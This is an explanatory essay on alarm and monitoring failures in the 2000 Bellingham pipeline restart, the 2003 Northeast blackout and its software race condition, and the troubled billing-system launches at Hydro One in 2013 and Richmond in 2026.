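### Restarting a broken pipeline

At about 4:00 the controller asked his supervisor whether he could restart the pipeline, and the supervisor said yes. The block valve had closed many times before, and each restart had gone well. The only recorded evidence of a rupture, a sudden fall in pressure upstream of Bayview, was stored on the backup computer and probably wasn't available until 4:04 or later. Six months after the Bayview terminal had opened, Olympic still had no ready-made screen for pressure trends there, so the controller would have had to build one himself.

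The controller opened the block valve at 4:11 and began starting pumps at 4:16. At 4:24 a driver who had smelled fumes on a bridge called the emergency services. Olympic's leak-detection software issued its first alert at 4:29. It needed at least 15 minutes of normal data from the SCADA system before it could analyse anything, so the computer failure had also disrupted the leak alarm. The controller started another pump about two minutes after the alert. An Olympic employee on his way home then rang the control room to report the smell, and by 4:34 the controller had closed the valves around the break.

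The restart caused about a third of the spill, 1,890 of 5,638 barrels of petrol. The rest drained out of the broken line. At 5:02 the petrol in the creek caught fire. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and an 18-year-old, probably overcome by the fumes, drowned.

The controller and his supervisor declined to speak to the NTSB because of a criminal investigation, so nobody can be sure what they saw or believed. The controllers all used one login, so the computer could not record who had done what. The companies involved later pleaded guilty to several charges and reached a $112 million settlement. The case produced the first conviction of a pipeline company under a 1979 federal safety law.

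### When a leak alarm has an innocent explanation

The NTSB thought the Bellingham controller probably believed that part of the pipeline was only partly full, a condition called slack line. Leak-detection software compares how much liquid enters a pipe with how much leaves it. If 1,000 barrels go in during an hour and 900 come out, the missing 100 may have leaked, or they may be filling an empty section, as often happens after a restart. A controller who has seen dozens of harmless alarms of this kind can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

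In 2010, staff in charge of an oil pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, explained away leak alarms for about 17 hours. More leak sensors would not necessarily have solved this, because people can explain away a second alarm in the same way as the first.

Keeping count of the missing liquid can eventually rule out refilling as the explanation, because an empty section can hold only a limited amount. If it has room for 300 barrels and the pipeline is losing 100 an hour, refilling can explain the loss for three hours at most. After that there must be a leak or a faulty meter, and the controller should shut down the line in either case. A company can work out that limit in advance and make the shutdown compulsory, so that the controller doesn't have to argue for it while colleagues expect the oil to keep moving. It could also choose a much shorter limit, since a leak of 100 barrels an hour does considerable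 damage in three hours.

### The control-room rule of 2009

Bellingham was one of several accidents that drew attention to pipeline control rooms. An NTSB presentation published by PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, lists it with accidents in Kentucky, Texas and Maryland, all within ten months. In 2009 the government responded with a rule on control-room management, which gave pipeline companies duties concerning controllers' fatigue, the handling of alarms, and controllers' authority.

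The duties on authority and alarms address problems that appeared at Bellingham, where the controller asked his supervisor before restarting the line, but neither had found out why the pressure had changed. Clear authority helps if the controller can refuse to restart until someone has found the cause, but it helps less if the company still treats a shutdown as the controller's mistake. Alarm management as ISA-18.2 describes it should reduce the number of alarms that controllers learn to ignore. The NTSB did not list fatigue among the causes of the Bellingham accident, though tired people are probably more likely to accept the first explanation that comes to mind.

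The rule could not have prevented every failure described here. It applies to pipelines, so it would not have covered the reservoir at Taum Sauk. Even on pipelines, better-rested controllers with fewer alarms could not have repaired Olympic's relief valve or moved a sensing line in the Merrimack Valley. Engineers, mechanics and managers outside the control room were responsible for those faults.

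Neither of the later accidents is a fair test of the rule. Marshall happened the year after the rule was issued, too soon to judge it, and the pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley worked without commands from a controller. Major ruptures are also rare, so it could take many years to tell whether the rule has reduced them. Government regulators could learn more quickly by counting how often controllers stop a line because of an unexplained alarm, and how many of those stops prove unnecessary. If a company reports no unnecessary stops, its controllers are probably waiting too long.

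## The alarm failure behind the blackout of August 2003

Pipeline staff at Marshall explained away the leak alarms they received, but grid operators in Ohio stopped receiving alarms on 14 August 2003. Their alarm program had a *silent failure*, meaning that it stopped working and gave no sign that it had stopped. For nearly an hour and a half, operators at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. During that time, three of the company's main lines touched trees and disconnected.

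The blackout that followed hit an area of eight US states and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The day was hot but otherwise ordinary, and FirstEnergy had met higher demand before. Investigators modeled the grid as it was at 3:05 p.m., just before the first of the three lines tripped, and found that it could still have survived any one of the more than 800 failures they tested.

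### A forgotten timer at the regional coordinator

FirstEnergy ran its own part of the grid, but the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to watch over it. MISO was the reliability coordinator for 37 control areas. It relied on a state estimator, a program that fits a model of the grid to imperfect measurements, and on a contingency analysis that uses the estimator's results.

At about 12:15 p.m. the estimator produced a result that did not fit its measurements. A line belonging to another utility, Cinergy, was out of service, but MISO's model still showed it as connected because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for reporting its status. While working on the problem, an analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the record and had a good result by 1:00, but he forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

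Nobody noticed until about 2:40. Staff restarted the timer, but the estimator failed again because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had hit a tree at 2:02. That line was in the territory of PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and MISO's estimator had no automatic link to the line's status either.

According to the task force's computer timeline, a MISO engineer worked out at 3:08 which line was out of service, removed it from the model and got a valid result. He told the control room operators, but their outage schedule showed the line in service, so they told him to put it back. The estimator failed again. At 3:29 he asked them to call PJM, which confirmed that the line had been out for almost an hour and a half. MISO's tools were running automatically again by 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

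The estimator's mathematics worked both times, since a large mismatch indicates a wrong record. The timer's failure produced no warning because a program that isn't running can't report an error. A display showing the age of the last result, with a warning after ten minutes, would have revealed the problem while the analyst was still at lunch.

MISO also had a simpler tool for watching important groups of lines, but the tool took its list of outages from a shared database that some companies updated only once a day. NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (July 2004), concluded that with accurate outage data this tool would have shown a dangerous condition on FirstEnergy's network as early as 3:10.

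### The alarms stop

At 1:31 p.m. a 597 MW generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, disconnected, and FirstEnergy had to bring more power into the Cleveland area over its lines. Its operators knew about the loss and telephoned other power stations for help with falling voltages, but they did not check what would happen if a line failed next. The company had a program for checking this, but it had caused trouble since it was installed in 1995. Staff ran it by hand when they had doubts, and nobody used it that afternoon.

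The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14. FirstEnergy's alarm program was part of a larger energy management system, General Electric's XA/21, and most of the rest kept working. The system still collected correct measurements and sent them to neighbouring companies. An operator who knew about the failure could have found the lost lines, though slowly, by paging through the displays.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | What FirstEnergy's staff knew |
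|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | The alarm program stalls | Operators keep working as if it were running |
| 2:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over | The computer staff receive an automatic page |
| 2:54 | The backup fails | The computer staff start repairs without telling the operators |
| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | Nobody notices |
| 3:08 | The main server restarts, but the alarm program is still frozen | The computer staff think they have fixed the problem |
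| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | Operators notice falling voltages but not the lost line |
| 3:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating | A neighbouring utility tells them at 3:45 |
| 3:42 | Smaller lines around Akron are overloading and tripping | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms have failed |
| 4:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failures begin to spread beyond Ohio | It is too late to act |

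While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. The strip chart pens drew straight lines because they kept plotting the last measurement. Automatic generation control also stopped, although the task force found that this had no apparent effect on the blackout.

### The race condition

Investigators found no malicious cause. Some people had suspected the Blaster worm, which began spreading across the internet three days before the blackout, but it targeted Windows, and FirstEnergy's system did not run on Windows. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how a small team at GE Energy, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, found the fault about eight weeks after the blackout, in an alarm routine of roughly a million lines of code. The fault was a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on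 which of two processes reaches a step first.

Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained that a coding mistake had let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the computer keeps waiting alarms in a chain, where each entry points to the next. At first, the chain contains only alarm 7, followed by the end marker. Two processes then each receive a message that alarm 8 has occurred. Both processes are programmed to check whether alarm 8 is already in the chain and, if it isn't, to make it point to whichever alarm is first and then put it first.

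| Step | Action | First in the chain | Alarm 8 points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A looks for alarm 8 and doesn't find it | 7 | nothing |
| 2 | Process B looks for alarm 8 and doesn't find it | 7 | nothing |
| 3 | Process A points alarm 8 to the first alarm, then puts 8 first | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Process B points alarm 8 to the first alarm, which is now 8 itself | 8 | 8 |

The alarm program then reads alarm 8, goes to the next entry, finds alarm 8 again, and never reaches the end of the chain. New alarms pile up behind it. If process A had finished before process B checked the chain, B would have found alarm 8 already there and done nothing. The usual remedy is a lock that makes the second process wait until the first has finished.

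At FirstEnergy, inputs waiting for the stalled alarm program overflowed the space set aside for them. The main server failed 27 minutes after the last valid alarm, because the program had stalled, because data were queuing for remote terminals, or both. The system then moved the stalled program intact to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Moving a program intact preserves waiting alarms when hardware breaks, but it also carries over any corrupted data. Olympic's backup computer at Bellingham probably failed for a similar reason.

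### Why it took eight weeks to find

The bug appeared only if the two processes collided within a few milliseconds. Unum said that GE's customers had run the system for more than three million hours without triggering it. If it appeared once in three million hours, one copy running day and night would show it about once every 340 years. GE's engineers therefore added delays to the program while feeding it alarms. Lengthening a gap from one millisecond to one second makes a collision roughly a thousand times more likely.

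Unum doubted that more testing would have found the bug. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, blamed the industry for ignoring decades of research on designing reliable software. I think they were answering different questions, since design can prevent a bug that is almost impossible to find by testing.

FirstEnergy could have protected itself from the bug without finding it. A separate program could have sent a harmless test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer if the alarm did not arrive. Operators would then have known about the failure by about 2:16, 49 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. Checking only that the alarm program was running would not have been enough, because a program stuck in an infinite loop is still running. When the computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08, its diagnostics confirmed that every expected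 process was active, but the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

FirstEnergy also had reason to expect such a failure. Its staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and one experienced operator said that the failure did not surprise him. When the computer staff learned at 3:42 that the alarms were not working, they discussed restarting the entire system. They decided against it because the grid was by then in trouble and operators would have lost their remaining displays. A full restart early the next morning fixed the fault.

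### The telephone calls

People outside the control room kept telling FirstEnergy that something was wrong. At 2:32, American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, called to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator saw no sign of it. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from its substation, and the operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat their evidence as a "fluke".

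From 3:35 the calls came faster. Operators at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about swings in voltage, and at 3:46 warned that the reactor was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, which the operator's screen correctly showed as still carrying power. As late as 3:56, FirstEnergy's staff thought the trouble was on AEP's network.

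The operators were making the omission error typical of automation bias, and the way FirstEnergy had organised the control room made it harder to correct. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for lines. Each desk kept its own handwritten log, so a clue that reached one person often did not reach the others. One log has an entry at 2:14 about the loss of alarms, but the operator may have written it later. FirstEnergy also had no map board, a large wall display of the network that many control rooms used. NERC pointed out that the lack of alarms was itself a clue, since scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in those 90 minutes.

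The companies did not agree on what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy's emergency limit for the Sammis–Star line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of electrical load), while AEP, PJM and MISO used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been 92% of FirstEnergy's limit but 12% over the limit the others used. When PJM called at 3:56 to report an emergency overload on that line, FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

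### Did a software bug cause the blackout?

The task force named four groups of causes, and only the second concerns the alarms. First, FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the Cleveland–Akron area was, particularly how easily its voltage could collapse. Second, FirstEnergy's operators did not know what condition their network was in. Third, the company had let trees grow too tall under its lines. Fourth, the reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM, had not given FirstEnergy useful warnings.

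NERC used a stricter test, counting something as a cause only if it was a direct link in the chain of events and removing it could have prevented the blackout. It kept the last three groups but moved FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltages to a list of other deficiencies, because a voltage collapse did not start the blackout. NERC also did not count the bug as a cause. It argued that "the alarm processor failed" describes a machine, and that the causes lay in what people had decided or neglected to do. It listed five: FirstEnergy had no system to detect an alarm failure, its computer staff did not inform the operators, they did not test the alarms fully after the restart, the operators had no other way to see the whole network, and there was no regular contingency analysis.

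NERC's test can be applied to the bug and the trees separately. Without the bug, the Harding–Chamberlin line would still have hit a tree at 3:05, but an alarm would have sounded, and the operators would have had 27 minutes before the next line failed. They might have used that time well, but they had no simulator training and did not routinely check what the next failure would do.

Without the overgrown trees, all three lines would probably have stayed in service. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at less than half of its rating. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that three such lines would fail at random within half an hour. Had the lines stayed in service, the operators would have worked through the afternoon without alarms, and few people outside the company would have heard of the alarm failure. On this comparison, the trees mattered more than the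 bug, although NERC warned that the loss of the Perry nuclear plant could also have led to a voltage collapse that day.

FirstEnergy's tree-cutting was nevertheless normal for the industry. The company cut trees along its lines on a five-year cycle, as other companies did, and flew over the lines twice a year, but it is hard to judge from the air how close a treetop is to a wire. The crew that saw the Hanna–Juniper line fail was clearing trees only three spans away. A consultant's study for the task force concluded that the industry's usual practice was not good enough.

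### When somebody could still have stopped it

The grid needed no drastic action until 3:05, when the first line tripped. One more failure could then have pushed other lines past their emergency limits, and NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the system safe again.

The task force modelled what would have happened if operators had deliberately cut off customers in the Cleveland–Akron area, a step called *load shedding*. Cutting 500 MW before 3:41 might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which had already touched a tree, but according to the model it would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. The amount needed grew quickly after 3:41. Just before the Sammis–Star line tripped, operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW to save it.

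The Cleveland-Akron area was using 6,715 MW that day, so 500 MW was about 7% of its demand and 1,500 MW about 22%. The blackout affected 61,800 MW. An operator who cut off 1,500 MW would have prevented an outage about 40 times larger, but would have had to explain a deliberate local blackout without anyone knowing what it had prevented.

He also might not have managed it in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few blocks of customers by remote control. Its load-shedding plan was designed for electricity shortages and relied on staff driving out to switch districts off in turn. The company had no automatic scheme to cut load when voltage fell. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to reduce power sales across the region by 350 MW instead. Such reductions usually took 30 to 60 minutes, and investigators found that this one would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the overloaded line was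 going to local customers.

At 4:05:57 the protective relays on the Sammis–Star line measured high current and low voltage, as they would in a short circuit, and disconnected the line. Relays elsewhere disconnected overloaded lines in the same way. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, called the blackout "largely preventable" but said nothing could have stopped it once it reached a certain size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

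AEP and PJM could see an overload but could not switch off customers in Cleveland. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do so, and under NERC's policies the responsibility, but they did not know that they needed to. MISO's position was weaker still, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO authority over its members. The task force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway if it had understood what was happening.

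### Making the rules compulsory

NERC identified seven violations of its standards, most of them by FirstEnergy and MISO. It could not fine anyone, because the standards were voluntary and industry members voted on them. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, under FERC's supervision, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

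GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities in the autumn of 2003. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy installed GE's fixes and sped up its plan to replace the whole system. NERC required FirstEnergy to run a contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes. The task force wanted computer staff to get the operators' consent before doing anything that affected their monitoring tools.

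All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved already held NERC certificates, but the examination covered mainly basic operation, with little on emergencies. In February 2004 NERC therefore ordered at least five days a year of emergency training with realistic simulations. The task force also wanted computer staff to train for abnormal behaviour in the automation, so they would understand what an operator loses when a server goes down.

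The likely consequences of shedding load were a bigger problem for operators than a lack of formal authority to do it. The task force recommended shielding operators from lawsuits and employer retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. The mandatory standards close the gap in MISO's authority by requiring utilities to follow a reliability coordinator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

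It took until 2018 for a NERC standard to require control rooms to have a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails. Bainbridge had suggested the idea twenty years before the blackout.

### The Southwest blackout of 2011

The mandatory standards had been in force for four years when grid operators in the south-west similarly failed to see what was happening on their networks. On 8 September 2011 a major line in Arizona tripped while a technician was switching equipment at a substation. The grid should have survived the loss of one line, but power surged onto smaller networks nearby, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no electricity.

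No alarm program had crashed this time. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the Californian desert, owned one of the smaller networks. Its contingency analysis had already shown that losing one of two transformers would overload the other enough to disconnect it, but the operator was not watching the results. Both transformers tripped within a minute after the line did. FERC and NERC also found that companies did not know enough about their neighbours' networks, which had been a problem in Ohio too.

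Accountability had changed more than awareness. In 2003 NERC could do little more than publish a list of violations. The district later agreed to a $12 million penalty, most of which it could spend on improving reliability.

### Has it improved since?

NERC still treats the loss of control-room information as a serious risk. Its *Energy Management Systems Special Performance Assessment (2018–2019)*, published in March 2021, and *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) both examined failures of the kind of system that FirstEnergy lost. The later one notes that NERC's 2021 list of eleven risks included loss of situational awareness, which is operators' knowledge of the grid's condition. The industry was still working on the problem eighteen years after the blackout, but that doesn't show whether such failures had become rarer.

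The grid as a whole has done better. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's finding that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe. NERC (2025) also reports that operators did not have to shed load during two major winter storms in 2024, and partly credits better preparation of power stations for cold weather. These are real gains, but they don't measure whether alarms work, and FirstEnergy's operators also shed no load in 2003, when their alarms had failed.

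A better test would be how often alarm programs and estimators fail, how long operators take to notice, and how well operators perform in drills where a tool fails without warning. BTW Media points out that the public record lacks such evidence, including current data on alarm system health, backup switching results, and drill performance. The rules now require somebody to notice a failure like the one at 2:14, but outsiders have no good way to check how quickly that would happen.

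## Utilities replace their billing systems, 2006 to 2026

FirstEnergy responded to its 2003 alarm failure partly by replacing its control-room system sooner than planned. Replacing a system is also risky, and the best-documented examples are in billing. A utility may keep the same customer information system for 15 or even 30 years, so the people managing a replacement have often never managed one before. Many utilities move every customer to the new system over a single weekend.

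### Why the changeover is risky

The utility first has to convert its records. A program copies each account's address, tariff, meter number, past readings, payments and debts from the old database into the new one. Even a low error rate affects many accounts. If an account has 20 items of data and the conversion gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 2% of accounts will have at least one mistake. For a utility with 1.3 million customers, that is about 26,000 accounts.

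One wrong piece of data can make a bill far too high. Suppose a utility replaces a customer's five-digit meter when the dial shows 45,200, and the new meter starts at zero. The conversion to the new billing system copies 45,200 as the last reading but attaches it to the new meter. When that meter reaches 310, the billing program calculates usage as if the dial had passed 99,999 and started again. It charges for 55,110 units instead of 310, so at 20 cents a unit the customer gets a bill for $11,022 instead of $62.

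A range check should catch that bill, but it relies on records of the customer's past use, which the conversion may also have damaged. The new program also has its own rules for what to reject, so an account that a clerk used to correct by hand every month may now fail at a different step, where nobody expects it.

Replacing a billing system also changes its connections to other companies. A billing program takes in meter readings, sends bills to a printer and exchanges payment files with banks. If the utility issues new account numbers, a payment that a customer's bank sends with the old number may not reach the account. KPAX's *City of Missoula launches new water billing system* reports that Missoula, Montana, kept every account number when it replaced its 33-year-old water billing software. At launch, the city expected that this would let such payments carry over.

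Staff also lose their workarounds. An experienced clerk may know that a certain school's bill fails every August and which entry to fix. That knowledge was never in the old database, so no conversion can copy it. As a result, staff correct errors most slowly when errors are most common.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose 10,000 exceptions arrive each week and staff can clear 8,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 a week and reaches 20,000 after ten weeks. The utility then hires enough people to clear 11,000 a week. The backlog now shrinks by only 1,000 a week, so it takes another 20 weeks to disappear.

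In practice it can take longer. Experienced clerks have to stop clearing exceptions to train new clerks. Customers who haven't received bills call, and staff have to look into their accounts. An account that stays stuck for a month also misses its next bill, and the eventual catch-up bill may become an exception too.

The number of exceptions cleared is a poor measure of progress, because it can be high while the backlog grows. If staff take the easy cases first, a few thousand customers with difficult accounts may wait most of a year. A manager needs to know how many accounts are still waiting and how long the oldest cases have been open.

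### Hydro One decides to launch

In 2013, the province of Ontario owned all of Hydro One, which distributed electricity to 1.3 million customers there. The Ontario Ombudsman's *In the Dark* (2015) gives an unusually full account of how the company replaced its billing system, drawing on 190 interviews and more than 150,000 internal emails. The ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and makes recommendations, but cannot order them to do anything.

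In 2011 Hydro One set aside 180 million Canadian dollars to replace a billing system from 1998 that the vendor no longer supported. It expected up to $172 million in benefits over seven years. The launch date slipped from October 2012 to March 2013, and then to the long weekend in May.

The company had planned to run its tests one after another, but overlapped them as time ran short. When tests overlap, staff can't fix everything one test finds before the next begins, and a repair may break something that has already passed. Testing went on until the night before the launch, and the company went ahead with 232 known defects, none of which it put in the most severe category.

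A separate team advised the chief executive on whether the business was ready. It rated the project "orange", or not ready, in February and "yellow" in April, when it supported a May launch. The team was not responsible for judging the software, and it never asked the call-centre agents or their trainers whether the agents were prepared. In a survey after the training, 43% of 300 call-centre staff said they did not feel prepared to use what they had learned.

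The chief executive decided to launch and repair the remaining faults afterwards, because the old system was slow and at risk of crashing. He later told the ombudsman that he would still have launched in May, but with a much stronger plan for customers who got no bills or only estimates. Without knowing how likely a crash was, it is hard to say whether waiting would have been safer. But asking the call-centre agents would have taken very little effort, and the company could have prepared payment plans and explanatory letters without moving the date.

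### What customers received

The number of accounts not getting bills rose from 12,000 just before the launch to 89,107 in June 2013. The conversion also put wrong addresses on the bills of about 68,000 customers. On 18 June the system estimated the use of 27,575 accounts even though it had their actual readings. In August another fault added old consumption to the new bills of 8,200 accounts.

Automatic payments made such errors more expensive. Within three days of the launch, Hydro One had taken too much money from 140 customers' bank accounts, including $58,000 from one customer. The fault involved bills that staff had cancelled in the old system but whose records the conversion had carried into the new one. In August an employee reported that the company had tried to take $10,000 from his father-in-law's church, and asked how a bill 200 times larger than normal had passed "all the checks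 and balances".

In one case, a bank telephoned a retired customer in Timmins to say that Hydro One was trying to withdraw more than $10,000. He stopped the payment, and Hydro One agreed that the amount was excessive, but it later withdrew an even larger sum without warning. It returned the money and eventually cut the bill to $778.

Hydro One changed the meter of a woman in Huntsville in February 2013, but because of a backlog nobody updated her record. The new system's checks flagged her readings as implausible and blocked her bills until a person could review them. She received no bills for nine months, and then an estimated bill for $1,800.

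A collections company demanded $18,000 from a man who had sold his house in Inglewood, when he owed $56.35. Hydro One admitted the mistake in November 2013, but nine months later a second collections company began pursuing him for the same $18,000. Hydro One had evidently not corrected every copy of the figure.

Most of the wrong bills had smaller errors. Hydro One told the ombudsman in November 2014 that customers had overpaid on about 19,000 accounts, by an average of $26, and underpaid on about 14,000, by an average of $47. It wrote off the underpayments. The ombudsman put the number of people affected at well over 100,000, or at least one customer in 13. By May 2015 his office had received 10,565 complaints about Hydro One, more than it had received about any other organisation in its 40 years. Nearly 10,000 came after he announced his investigation, so the figure partly reflects publicity.

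### Too many exceptions and too many calls

Hydro One had expected the new system to produce 400,000 billing exceptions a year, or about 7,700 a week. The backlog peaked at 114,754 in the week of 12 August 2013. In February 2014 the chief executive told the board that staff had cleared 700,000 exceptions, but did not mention that about 93,200 remained.

If staff cleared the 700,000 exceptions over the whole period since the launch, they averaged around 18,000 a week. That was more than twice as many as the company had expected to receive, but about 20,000 a week were arriving. Between August and February the backlog fell by roughly 800 a week, a pace at which clearing it would have taken more than two years. Hydro One increased its technical support staff from 40 to 132, and then to 152 in May 2014, and repaired the faults that caused the exceptions. By December 2014 the backlog had fallen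 to 12,717.

The call centre had a similar problem. Hydro One had planned for 20% more routine calls in the first month, each taking 20% longer, which comes to 44% more work. It had 40% more staff in place, roughly enough for that forecast. But billing calls rose by 54%, from 55,147 in May to 84,966 in the first month after the launch, and the average call went from 305 seconds to 450 or more. Together that is about 2.3 times as much work.

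A private company ran the call centre and could have to pay Hydro One a penalty if its staff answered too few calls promptly. Hydro One's managers pressed for shorter calls, although a senior manager at the call centre warned them that this would increase complaints. One agent told investigators that some colleagues hung up on customers or pretended not to see a problem on the account. If a customer then rang again, that counted as another answered call.

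Hydro One had suspended its checks on call quality in autumn 2012 to free up staff, and did not resume them until April 2014. It still surveyed customers, but the surveys showed satisfaction rising from 78% in 2012 to 80% in 2013. A general survey can easily miss a serious problem that affects one customer in 13, since the other twelve may be happy.

### "Nothing systemic"

Hydro One's staff met the ombudsman's office in July 2013 to discuss the growing number of complaints. Internal emails show that they had removed mention of the new system from their script beforehand. In August, after an employee told the ombudsman's staff that she knew of no general billing problem, her manager praised her and asked colleagues to "keep holding the line".

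The Ontario Energy Board, the province's electricity regulator, toured the call centre that month and heard nothing about the system's problems. When it asked about billing complaints in September, a Hydro One official wrote back that about 10,000 customers had not received a bill since the changeover and that, apart from some small groups of other issues, there was "nothing systemic". The 10,000 may have covered only customers who had never had a bill from the new system, leaving out those whose bills had stopped later. That would make the figure defensible, but not the claim that there was nothing systemic.

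Percentages also made the problem look smaller. In January 2014 a company representative told reporters that only 0.8% of customers had never received a bill under the new system, and that Hydro One had solved the problem. According to company records, customers on some 2,000 accounts had still never received a bill in February. Managers had stopped reporting these accounts separately because the system had issued a bill for each one and then cancelled it.

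Hydro One's board heard in November that complaints were four times the normal number but under control. Its former chair did not believe that executives had deliberately misled anyone. The ombudsman accepted that some executives might have trusted the technology too much to see what was happening, but found that at least some managers had concealed the problems. Relief may also have kept experienced staff from seeing them, because the company's 1998 changeover had delayed 200,000 bills and they thought this one had gone better.

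### Repairs and the company's reply

The ombudsman announced his investigation on 4 February 2014. Within days, Hydro One set its system to hold bills that covered several months, so that staff could add an explanation and offer an interest-free payment plan. It also held 4,341 bills that would have triggered large withdrawals from customers' bank accounts, and telephoned those customers for consent. Hydro One could have set up these holds before the launch, since catch-up bills were a predictable result of clearing a backlog.

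On 10 February the Energy Board called on Hydro One to limit estimated billing to 90 days. An executive replied that "estimated reads are a reality in the utility industry" and promised repairs. During the investigation, about 39,000 customers were still getting estimates for more than 90 days. Ontario also limited back-billing of residential customers to two years, and the ombudsman had to recommend that Hydro One train its staff to apply that limit.

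The recovery was first projected to cost $47.8 million but cost $88.3 million, nearly half of what the company had set aside for the whole system. The board reduced the 2013 bonuses of the chief executive and other senior people but did not cancel them all. Two customer service executives left, and the government replaced the chair.

Hydro One's chief executive publicly took responsibility. He maintained that the launch had succeeded by any technical standard, but called the problems for 5% of customers "awful". The company accepted all 65 of the ombudsman's recommendations to it. In a 66th, the ombudsman asked the provincial government, which planned to sell 60% of Hydro One, to preserve customers' right to complain to his office. The energy ministry replied that this oversight would end after a transition period. Customers would then have to take such complaints to an ombudsman employed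 by the company.

The ombudsman blamed Hydro One's inward-looking culture more than its software. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which the board had hired to review the project, listed an overambitious timetable first among eight causes. These explanations are compatible, since the tight timetable and overlapping tests explain why so many bills were wrong, and the culture explains why the company took nine months to tell customers what was happening.

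### Richmond, 2026

Richmond, Virginia, launched its new billing system on 26 May 2026, after nearly two years of work. The city's public utilities department's main vendors were Oracle, whose contracts came to $15.7 million (Layne, 2026, *Emails show problems with Richmond's rollout of new billing system*), and Kubra, which handled bill printing and payments. Five days before the launch, the department was still arguing with Kubra about whether anyone would be available to help on launch day. Kubra then made an exception and provided support.

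By 10 a.m. on launch day, a senior official had received 80 error messages. WTVR's *Emails show Richmond DPU raised 'urgent' concerns amid mounting billing issues*, based on hundreds of pages of internal emails, reports that staff had listed at least 18 defects by June. Some bills were missing, others had several meter readings or wrong information, and some customers' automatic payments had not been activated.

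City leaders called the launch a success but, according to WTVR's *Richmond utility billing errors impact 15,000 accounts*, later said that about 15,000 accounts had payment-processing problems. One customer found she had two accounts, one showing more than $600 and the other about $100. The city had also issued new ten-digit account numbers but did not plan to send postcards with them until the week of 13 July, seven weeks after the launch. Customers who phoned about their accounts described waiting for hours.

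The department noticed the faults quickly but needed Kubra's help to repair some of them. On 11 June it asked for a call about the billing problems, on the 16th it called the matter urgent, and on the 22nd it asked for Kubra's executives. Kubra's president offered to talk on the 24th, 13 days after the first request. Two days later another Kubra executive apologised and wrote that the disruptions had affected 25% of the department's customers.

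Bills could be stopped before the system was repaired. On 21 July the department asked for a pause so that bills could be checked before they went out, and the pause lasted a week. Because it began eight weeks after the launch, many customers had probably already received a wrong or confusing bill.

On 6 August more than 5,700 customers still had no bill, and the department had about 10,000 billing items outstanding, down from at least 15,000 a week earlier. One week's fall is a poor basis for a forecast, particularly if staff had closed many similar items at once, but clearing 5,000 a week would have finished the list by late August. The department had already missed its own 31 July deadline for repairs. In *Richmond DPU misses deadline to fix billing problems*, Jones found business customers whose accounts were still wrong after two visits to a city office.

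*Richmond restaurant owner says a DPU billing error automatically pulled $60,000* (Jones, 2026) reports a restaurant owner's claim that a billing error led to an automatic withdrawal of about $60,000 from her bank account. Her account doesn't establish which fault was responsible. The withdrawal she describes resembles those at Hydro One, where a limit on the size of automatic payments would have stopped the worst cases, whatever their cause.

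When city leaders admitted in September that they had mishandled the rollout, the mayor defended the city by arguing that its core data were sound, as Jones (2026) reports in *Richmond city leaders outline new DPU billing error fixes*. A spokesperson said that all meter readings had remained accurate, and the department had earlier explained that a bill's summary could be wrong even though the charges and payments behind it were right. If the readings are accurate, the city can recalculate every bill from them. But accurate readings don't guarantee correct bills, and Kubra's list of urgent problems in June included errors in billing data and in how payments were posted. Customers who see only the summary can't tell whether the records behind it are correct.

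The spokesperson said that the city had charged no customer a late fee related to the transition, but "conversion related" late fees appear in the emails that Layne reviewed. Both could be true if the system added the fees and staff removed them, which would fit the city's statement in July that it had waived fees tied to the errors.

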